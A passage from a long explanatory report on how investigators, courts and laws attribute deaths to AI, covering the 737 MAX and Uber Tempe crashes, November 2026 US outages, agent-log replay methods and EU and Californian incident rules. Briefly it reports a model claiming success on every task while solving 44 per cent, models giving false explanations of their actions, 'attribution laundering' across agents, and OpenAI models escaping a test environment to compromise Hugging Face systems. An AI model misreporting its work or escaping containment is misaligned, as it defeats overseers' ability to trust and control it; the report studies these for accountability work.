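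The KNKT listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. Five concerned Boeing's design assumptions, MCAS's dependence on one sensor, the missing guidance for pilots and a warning message that did not work. Two concerned the sensor's repair and installation, one the incomplete log, and one the crew's handling of a difficult situation. The number of factors does not measure Boeing's share of responsibility, because the KNKT could have combined some factors or split others.

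Ethiopia's investigators were much more selective in naming causes for the second crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" due to false sensor data, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The probable cause statement did not include the crew's actions.

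The American investigators agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but they wanted it to include the crew's inadequate use of trim and engine power as well. They argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures they had. They thought a bird or another object had damaged the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. NTSB (2022) published these comments itself because the Ethiopian report had left them out.

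The French agency, the BEA, had helped to read the damaged recorders (BEA, 2023). It argued that studying the crew's actions more closely would have produced safety lessons beyond MCAS, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the BEA and the NTSB both said the Ethiopian investigators had ignored or suppressed information from the recorders.

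National interests may have influenced the argument. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the United States is home to Boeing and the regulator that approved the MAX. The French objection is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and its investigators had little obvious reason to protect Boeing.

The dispute matters less for counting deaths, because all three agencies accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to false data. If the flight would have landed safely without those commands, all 157 deaths trace to the software, even if better flying would also have prevented them. The crew's mistakes matter more for deciding which repairs and training would prevent another crash.

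### The Uber crash in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, did involve AI. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's own automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car's perception system had been trained on data to recognise objects, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed.

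The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. When the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The car slowed from 45 to 39 miles per hour only because it was preparing to turn right.

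The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Several changes might have saved Herzberg, but the evidence for each is different.

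| Change | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software predicts her path | The car brakes in time | Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | The car probably misses her | Volvo's simulations avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions |
| The operator watches the road | She avoids the crash or makes it less severe | The NTSB thought she would probably have had time |
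| Uber keeps a second operator in the car | Someone may notice Herzberg | Nobody tested this |

The claim in the first row comes from Uber, as Fortune (2019) reported, but it is plausible because the car was roughly 350 feet away when it detected Herzberg, and a car going 45 miles per hour can stop in about 100 feet if it brakes hard. Fortune also reported that Uber had cut the number of operators from two to one less than five months before the crash.

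The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

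The perception failure is not in that statement of causes. The NTSB discusses it in the detailed findings as a limitation whose risks Uber should have managed, because a system under development can be expected to make mistakes. This approach makes sense for preventing crashes, but a researcher who sorted deaths by official probable cause would file this death under human error, missing the AI's role, and file the Ethiopian crash under software. Neither label shows whether the deaths would have happened without the software's contribution.

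The death also shows how hard it is to separate AI from the code around it. A learned system misclassified Herzberg, but engineers had chosen to make the software discard its record of her earlier movements and hold back emergency braking. The car recorded all of this, so its decisions are easier to reconstruct than those of many AI agents.

### The moral crumple zone

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

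In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

The Uber case fits only in part. The operator was the only person convicted, and she was doing a job that people are known to do badly. But she had some control, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The 737 MAX fits less well. Some early commentary blamed the pilots, but in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the aircraft. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot, who was acquitted.

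In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people divide blame between humans and AI. They ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Everyone read a story in which a person and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each one's causal role and blame from 0 to 100.

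In the first experiment, a user asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. Comparing it with the second experiment shows how people judged the same act when done by a human and when done by an AI.

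| What the person or AI did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the hacking on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 94 | 74 |

The human got more blame in every row. Ratings of causal role followed the same pattern. The human scored 84 for carrying out the hacking on orders and the AI scored 62, although their actions were equally close to the harm. The human and AI scores came from separate groups of participants, which weakens the comparison. The second group was about seven years older on average, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

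These results support one part of Elish's idea, that people judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same act, but they don't show that the nearest human takes the machine's share of the blame. When the AI chose to hack the bank, participants blamed it more than the user. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role and rated the user lower than before, even in a version where the user had left the AI unsupervised. If blame always fell on the nearest human, participants should have blamed that user more.

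The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. An accident report that lists six software components and one pilot might therefore make the pilot seem less responsible than a report that groups the components as "the software".

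None of the stories involved a death, or a person whose job was to watch a machine and step in. Carro and Lagnado also cite earlier studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, so evidence from bank hacking may not apply to Tempe. And Elish is concerned with the actions of companies, courts and the press as well as first impressions. A company can shift blame towards an operator even if most people would have blamed someone or something else.

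Blame can also shift from people to the machine. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) warns that institutions may escape scrutiny by saying that an algorithm made the decision. Its main example is a lawsuit by families of dead patients, who allege that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used a faulty algorithm to deny care. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made all the decisions, which is the opposite of the defence the article warns about. Killoran and Park suggest treating public anger at an AI as a clue to which people or institutions failed. That seems sensible, but their article is an opinion piece, and public anger is poor evidence of what caused a particular death.

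### Gross and net deaths

After the Tempe investigation, the NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018 and linked the large majority of these deaths to human error. Automated vehicles could prevent many such deaths, but they also make errors. A driverless fleet can therefore kill some people and still reduce total deaths, like the AI dispatcher that saved more callers than it lost.

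*Gross deaths* are the deaths that would not have happened without the software. *Net deaths* also take account of the people it saved:

net deaths = deaths caused − deaths prevented

Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers covering 10 billion miles would have crashes that kill 120 people. A driverless fleet covers the same distance and 24 people die. Investigators find that 14 of them would have died with human drivers too, so the fleet caused the other 10 deaths. It also prevented 106 of the original 120:

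10 − 106 = −96

The same fleet was therefore involved in 24 deaths, caused 10 of them, and reduced total deaths by 96. A regulator deciding whether to take the cars off the road should look mainly at the reduction in total deaths, although victims' families need to know about the deaths the fleet caused.

Real fleets have not driven far enough to give such clear figures for deaths. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or about 1.5 deaths over the distance Waymo had driven. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, so by a simple count they look slightly worse than human drivers.

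Two people died in crashes involving Waymos, but the number of gross deaths could be zero. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. A human driver in the Waymo's place would probably not have prevented the first death, and perhaps not the second.

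Even a perfect record would not have settled whether the cars were less deadly. If a fleet has no deaths in n miles, its true death rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For that limit to be as low as the human rate, the fleet would need

n = 3/(1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

This is why researchers look at less severe crashes, which are more common. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles. The company has an interest in the result, which also depends on which roads are used for the comparison, because city streets and motorways have different death rates. But a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of roads alone, so the fleet has probably prevented many more serious injuries than it has caused. It is reasonable to expect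 that it also reduces deaths, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

Crash data also leave out deaths that happen away from the car, such as one in San Francisco that fire department staff linked to two stopped Cruise taxis. A fleet that never hit anyone could still cause deaths by delaying ambulances, and these would belong in both the gross and the net count.

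## How can investigators tell whether an AI system took the decisive step?

When a driverless taxi stops in front of an ambulance, an AI is clearly driving. The American outages of November 2026 were harder to interpret because companies and agencies were using AI in or around several of the failed systems. It was unclear whether the AI had contributed.

### The ground stop of 13 November

On the day of the chlorine accident at Brühl, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures in the United States. Radar data and communications had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Departures resumed after more than four hours. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them.

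Three days earlier, the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 centres. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather and flight paths, to predict congestion. A team near Washington uses it to make recommendations, which go to the FAA's command centre and then to controllers (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). Officials and the vendor, Air Space Intelligence, denied any link to the failure. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

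Duffy said this on the evening of the failure, before anyone knew the cause, and both the FAA and the vendor had a stake in an $875 million system. Better evidence came later from the network itself. The FAA found that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised its older equipment. It traced the attempts to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. The network became stable once L3Harris blocked both sites, which amounts to a but-for test on the real network.

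The parties still disagree about what went wrong in El Dorado. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. He said a technician "forced it through" on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line, and the flood spread from a backup copper line. Duffy told senators the next day that the router was misconfigured and sent data round in a loop, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the device's maker, says the device worked as configured and wasn't a router.

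These accounts could all be partly right, and none involves AI. The router trouble also began before SMART's national launch. SMART could still have mattered if its data had reduced the network's spare capacity, which an investigator could check by comparing traffic before and after 10 November.

By 2 December no official account had linked a death to the ground stop, and there appear to be no public reports linking one to the other American outages that week. Some people may still have died. The FAA exempted medical flights, which removed the most obvious danger, but some stranded passengers probably drove instead. The disruption affected 1.5 million passengers over three days. If one in ten had driven 500 miles alone, they would have covered 75 million miles, and at the usual American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about one of them would have died, too few to detect in road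 statistics.

### Hurried patches for flaws that AI had found

The case for AI's involvement is stronger for some of the other outages. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the newspaper's report. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to an NSA outage and to "banking outages".

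The two reports may both come from the same private briefings, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed its outage on a software bug, and an FBI official traced it to software the bank had released earlier that day. That release could have included a fix for a flaw AI had found, but neither the bank nor the official blamed AI.

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, made the most dramatic claim, and it had the weakest support. He told Fox News that he believed AI was behind the failures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that Mullin got the theory from a technology contact he would not name, and that in the same interview he called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

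### Acting, advising and changing the conditions

"AI caused the outage" could mean at least three things. Suppose a faulty patch takes a hospital's records offline, and a patient dies after getting a drug she was allergic to.

| AI's involvement | How the patch came to be installed | What an investigator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acted | An AI agent installed it without asking anyone | The records would have stayed online if the agent had not acted |
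| A person followed the AI's advice | An AI recommended it and a technician approved it | The technician would have decided differently with other advice, or none |
| AI changed the conditions in which people acted | AI tools found hundreds of flaws, and the technician was rushing to fix them all | With fewer flaws to fix, the technician would have caught the fault |

The patient dies in each version, but the evidence comes from different places. The agent's action should appear in a computer log. To judge the effect of advice, an investigator needs to know what the technician saw on the screen and how often they rejected such recommendations. Overwork shows up in staffing records and in the number of patches.

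No public evidence shows that an AI agent took the step that set off any of the November outages. SMART is built to give advice. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of its vendor, said of its users that "they are the decider", but that does not show how often they overrule it. If the reports are right, the bank and NSA outages belong under changed conditions. They could also involve advice. Forlini points out that nobody outside knows whether the AI tools exaggerated the flaws or recommended too many changes at once.

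AI can cause more outages by changing conditions even if the quality of each patch stays the same. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that one fix in 1,000 causes a serious outage:

170 × 1/1,000 = 0.17 outages a month

1,400 × 1/1,000 = 1.4 outages a month

The number of outages rises eightfold, but an investigator who examined any one of them would find an ordinary human mistake. Leaving the flaws unpatched might still have been worse, because attackers have AI tools too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Investigators can't calculate the net number of deaths due to AI-driven patching, because nobody can list the attacks it prevented.

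### Why timing is weak evidence

Many people suspected SMART simply because the ground stop came three days after its launch. Such coincidences are common when organisations introduce AI often. Suppose an organisation launches or updates an AI tool about once every 30 days, at random times. The chance that it did so in the three days before a given outage is

1 − e^(−3/30) ≈ 10 per cent

If ten such organisations each have an outage unrelated to AI, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will follow an AI launch this closely, and the press will report that outage rather than the others.

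The outages may also have been less unusual than they seemed. Downdetector, which tracks outages, received nearly 6 million problem reports from the US in the week to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the service recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. This is some evidence against a large rise in outages from patching, though failures inside an agency such as the NSA may never appear in public reports.

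Investigators who rely on timing can also miss a real cause. Microsoft's Outlook defect had existed since July, so a search of the changes made in the three days before the outage would not have found it.

A comparison group would help. The FAA tested SMART around Washington and then extended it to all 22 centres at once, so there were no centres without it to compare. Suppose the FAA had started with 11 centres and exactly those 11 had failed. If 11 centres failed at random, the chance of that match would be about 1 in 700,000. But failures in a shared network aren't random, so the investigator would also have to check whether the 11 centres had something else in common, such as the same cable.

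It would also help to find a way the AI could have affected the equipment, or to see the fault return when somebody switched the AI back on. Doing so is usually too dangerous when lives depend on the system, so investigators need a way to test the AI's role on a copy of the system.

### What the logs have to contain

An AI agent typically consists of a language model and ordinary software that feeds it information and carries out its instructions. Each instruction, such as "install this patch" or "look up this patient", is a *tool call*. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed research on agents that write software and found that many apparent failures of the model began elsewhere in the system. For example, an agent may delete the wrong file because a search tool gave it an outdated list. If the log contained only the model's words, investigators would wrongly blame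 the model.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recording system for groups of agents that work together. It would record every use of a model, tool call, message between agents, change to stored memory, and task that one agent hands to another. The recorders sit outside the agents' control. They number the entries on each channel, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. They also include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next.

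HANSARD stores an agent's explanation of its own behaviour but does not treat it as evidence of a cause. This seems right, because language models can give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. Their reports of success can be just as unreliable. Jarmak describes a test in which one model submitted finished work in every trial, but an outside check found it had solved only 44 per cent of the tasks.

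A log can be incomplete even when every entry in it is true. An agent may send an ambulance and crash before recording that the order went through. A second agent, finding no record, may send another. An investigator who read only the agents' log would count one ambulance, so investigators have to check the log against the ambulance station's records.

### Replaying a run without one agent

With a good enough record, investigators can rerun the agents on a copy of the system with one removed and see whether the harm still happens. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, maintain a hospital's computers. Agent A installs a faulty patch, and the patient records go offline. Agent B has the same instructions but does nothing, because A has already done the job.

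HANSARD would handle the case in these steps:

1. Define the harm precisely, here "the records go offline". A replay can reproduce the outage but not a patient's death, so linking the two is still a job for doctors and coroners.
2. Rebuild the agents' surroundings from the record, with the same model versions and settings. When an agent makes a tool call, it gets the recorded reply and nothing happens in the real world.
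3. Run everything many times without changes, to check that the harm recurs.
4. Remove one agent, let the others react freely, and run it many times again.
5. Compare how often the harm happens.

The effect of an agent is

effect = P(harm) − P(harm without the agent)

where P is the share of replays in which the harm happens. The table shows invented results for the two agents.

| Agents removed | Outages in 100 replays | Effect |
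|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| A | 97 | 0.03 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

Agent A installed the patch, but removing A changes almost nothing, because agent B nearly always installs it instead. This is the pre-emption problem from the emergency-call example, and it is closely related to overdetermination. Sardianos and colleagues worry about *attribution laundering*, in which someone deliberately exploits this problem by spreading a harmful task over interchangeable agents so that no single agent makes a difference.

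Their solution is to repeat the test while holding some events at what actually happened, as in the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. B did nothing on the day, so the investigator removes A and keeps B idle. The records then stay online in every replay. A's effect is now 1, so A is a cause. The report would add that the investigator had to keep one other agent idle to show this. B is not a cause, since it took no action that could be removed.

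HANSARD also measures how much of the harm disappears only when several agents go at once:

ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one)/(effect of removing all agents)

For A and B, ρ is (1 − 0.03 − 0)/1 = 0.97. A value near 1 means no agent was decisive by itself but the group was. If A had instead written the patch and B had installed it, removing either would have prevented the outage, and ρ would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

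This is useful when both agents install the patch at the same moment. Holding B at what it actually did no longer helps, because B did install the patch, so the search finds no single agent to name as a cause. But ρ is 1, from which the investigator can conclude that the two agents together produced the outage. Sardianos and colleagues insist that such a search should report "no cause found" within its limits and never treat this result as clearing anyone. A high ρ doesn't prove bad intent either, because engineers often install a spare agent to keep the service running, which produces the same pattern.

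HANSARD divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which also gives an odd result. In the original example, A gets about 0.52 of the responsibility and B gets about 0.48, even though B did nothing. The paper reports causes separately from responsibility, which helps, but a newspaper that printed only the responsibility figures would mislead its readers.

A bigger weakness for tracing deaths is that the method removes an agent without replacing it. If an AI dispatcher dropped an emergency call, its measured effect would be zero, because no message would be sent with or without the dispatcher. For failures to act, investigators should replace the agent with one that does its job, as Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi do for faulty car parts.

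### Random outputs and changed surroundings

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions may install a patch in one run and not in the next. Each run is only one sample of what the agent might do (Jarmak), so a single replay that ends well does not show that the agent was harmless.

Suppose the outage recurs in only 30 of 100 replays, and in 24 of 100 when the investigator removes agent C. The apparent effect is 6 percentage points. The uncertainty in that difference is

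1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points either way, so C might have had no effect or even have reduced the risk. It would take about 420 replays of each version to shrink the margin to 6 points. HANSARD calls something a cause only if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is above a threshold that the investigators have to state. Otherwise they could lower the bar until they found a culprit.

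Recording the *seed*, the number that starts the random choices, can help investigators reproduce the original run. But once they remove an agent, the others receive different messages, and the same seed may lead them to quite different choices. However many replays the investigators run, the results show what agents like these tend to do in that situation, which is slightly different from what these particular agents would have done that morning.

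Changes in the agents' surroundings cause more trouble. In the original run, agent A may have asked a database which computers were in use and received an answer. In the altered run, B may ask a question that nobody asked on the day, so the record contains no reply. The investigator has to guess the reply or query the live database, which has since changed. The further the altered run departs from the original, the more it depends on such guesses.

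The model may have changed as well. Many companies use a model that runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can update it without telling them. An investigator who replays an August accident in November may be testing a different model under the same name. Even if the new model behaves safely, the old one may have been dangerous. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators in this position should make no causal claim, and that the largest gap in their proposal is how to tell when a replay is valid. Nobody has yet built or tested HANSARD, and the cost of recording so much in a busy system is unknown.

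### How often AI names the right agent

Replays are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried giving a language model the log of a failed task and asking which agent went wrong. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues released Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 systems of AI agents. In each log, human experts marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed.

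The best method named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Models that read the whole log at once were better at naming the agent, while those that read it one step at a time were better at finding the step.

Later that year *Abduct, Act, Predict*, by Alva West, Yixuan Weng and colleagues, had the model approximate a replay by inferring the cause of the failure, imagining a correction and predicting the result. The model found the right step in about 47 per cent of the logs from automatically designed systems and 29 per cent of those from hand-designed systems. The models in both studies are older and much less capable than those of late 2026, so these figures do not show what an automated investigator could achieve today.

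The 53.5 per cent rate is an average over many logs, so it does not establish that a finding about a particular accident meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". The chance of being right in that case could be much higher or lower. The benchmark's failures were also unfinished or botched tasks, which are very different from a death in a hospital. There may also be no single decisive error. If agents A and B would each have installed the faulty patch, correcting only one of them would not prevent the failure, so neither agent's error is decisive by the benchmark's definition. A named agent or step is best treated as a lead to be tested by a replay or against other records.

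The experts' labels are judgments too. Sardianos and colleagues want their system to produce evidence and leave humans to judge responsibility. As their reason, they cite an experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

### Evidence that developers hold

To run a replay, investigators need a working copy of the exact model, its settings, all the input it received before it acted, and the replies to its tool calls. If a person approved the action, they also need to know what that person saw. These records are often split among the company that made the model, the supplier of the agent software, the owners of the tools and the organisation that used the system, and none of them may have a complete set. Two widely used standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other do little to help investigators combine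 the records. According to Sardianos and colleagues, one has no built-in means of audit and the other provides only an identifier for matching messages.

Some of those who hold the evidence may also be suspects. After the ground stop, Duffy said that L3Harris had not provided logs of its network tests. The company disputed this, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). On 2 December Duffy's department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris over possible misrepresentations about testing, among other things. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and promised to cooperate. The FAA, which regulates the airspace and was L3Harris's customer, was still arguing about test logs nearly three weeks later. A bereaved family would have far less leverage over an AI developer than the FAA had over L3Harris.

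Developers have some legitimate reasons for refusing, since logs can contain patients' details and a model's inner workings are a trade secret. HANSARD would have each company publish only the fingerprints of its records as it creates them, and hand over the contents when the law requires it. A court could then check that a log was genuine without making the model public.

Sardianos and colleagues would also limit what investigators may conclude from the records they get. Investigators could use an account pieced together from ordinary logs only to form hypotheses. With a sealed and complete record, they could describe what happened, but they would also need replays to claim a cause. To name the company or person responsible, they would need independent records from more than one organisation. By that standard, the public evidence about the banks' patches supports only a hypothesis. The organisations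 also have to set up the recording before anything goes wrong, because investigators can't recover a seed or a tool's reply that nobody saved.

How long companies keep the records matters just as much, since deaths several steps away from the software can take years to surface. Sardianos and colleagues cite a six-month minimum from European rules. Microsoft's defect stayed dormant for more than three months, and the Australian coroners were still examining the Optus deaths after a year. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprints, which take up little space, for years and the contents for less time. Fingerprints can prove that a surviving log is authentic, but investigators also need the contents to replay an accident.

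## Which deaths do laws and incident registers attribute to AI?

Suppose a phone company uses an AI agent to balance its network traffic. The agent changes a setting by mistake, and the company's customers can't reach the emergency number for ten hours. Sixty people die who would have lived if their calls had connected. Assume that investigators can prove all of this, that the agent runs on one of the largest AI models, and that it had permission to change settings without human approval.

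Even when the facts are settled, only some rules count these deaths as deaths from AI. The table applies four laws to them, as well as the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the entry rule of the AI Incident Database, a public register.

| Rule | Deciding words | Do the 60 deaths count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" a death | Yes, but probably nobody has to report them as such |
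| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people, "a single incident" and a list of conduct | Probably not, because a mistaken setting is not on the list |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California's | Probably not |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect caused the death, which a court may presume | Possibly, one family at a time |
| OECD definition | The use of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" a death | Yes |
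| AI Incident Database | An AI system is "implicated" in an alleged harm | Yes, once someone publicly blames the agent |

### The EU's broad definition

The EU's AI Act (2024) has the broadest wording of the four laws. A single death counts as a "serious incident", even if the AI caused it only indirectly. The amendments of July 2026 did not change that definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

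The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains an indirect link using a but-for test. An incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The 60 deaths meet this test. The phrase "in its concrete form" may also cover deaths that an outage only hastened, which excess-death counts can miss.

The Commission's examples of indirect harm involve much shorter causal chains. In one, an AI system misreads a medical scan, and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment. The draft's phrase "secondary effects" leaves room for longer chains, but the draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If the phone company had given the agent access that its instructions forbade, the agent's maker could try to use that exclusion.

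The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. On that reading, harm that follows from an AI system working properly is not an incident. For example, if AI tools correctly find hundreds of security flaws, and an overworked technician then installs a faulty patch that takes a hospital offline, any resulting deaths fall outside the definition.

A serious disruption of critical infrastructure can count as an incident even if nobody dies, but only if it is irreversible. The Commission's examples include wrecked equipment and patient records that cannot be restored. A ten-hour outage is temporary, so it counts only if someone finds that it caused deaths.

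### Why nobody may have to report the deaths

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act covers only *high-risk* AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that prioritises emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. A network agent is on the list only if it is a "safety component" of critical digital infrastructure.

That has been harder to establish since the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble says that systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "automation" have no safety function, and balancing traffic seems to fit both descriptions. But the amended definition still covers a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that the consequences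 of a malfunction can be enough for a component to qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the route to high-risk status for infrastructure "a narrow gateway".

Even if the AI Act's reporting rules cover the agent, its provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) may have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 73*, makes this exception for providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting duties. The draft guidance applies it to all the infrastructure systems on the list, because other EU laws already make operators report outages. The provider of an agent that cut off emergency calls and killed 60 people would therefore not have to report the deaths under the AI Act, although the provider of a system that rations electricity in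 a way that systematically cuts off poor areas, one of the Commission's examples, would have to report that as discrimination.

The phone company would still have to warn the authorities of the outage within 24 hours under NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, but it would report the outage as a network failure. The draft may also apply the exception too broadly. Article 73 exempts providers that are themselves subject to equivalent duties, and a software firm that sold the agent to the phone company might not be subject to them.

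Providers of AI medical devices report deaths under medical device law rather than Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Article 73 does not apply at all to AI built into cars and aircraft.

The duty to report incidents seems to start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so they now apply from those dates, and providers can't report on high-risk systems before the rules that identify them apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also treats these as the starting dates for incident reports. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, which is formally correct for the article itself.

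Even then, a system already in use stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. But a private phone company's agent installed in 2026 could cause the outage in 2031 without triggering a report, if its design hadn't changed significantly.

A separate duty, already in force, requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. The article argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission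 was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For an outage today, this duty is the most likely way for an AI regulator to find out about the 60 deaths, but the model's maker would first have to learn that its model was running the agent.

### Why an accident may not be a catastrophe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents and, if they are big companies, to publish safety plans. Its central term, *catastrophic risk*, means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The 60 deaths exceed that threshold, and the model's contribution to them was plainly more than trivial. One wrong setting followed by one outage is probably a single incident, even though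 the victims died in 60 different places.

The case fails on conduct. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
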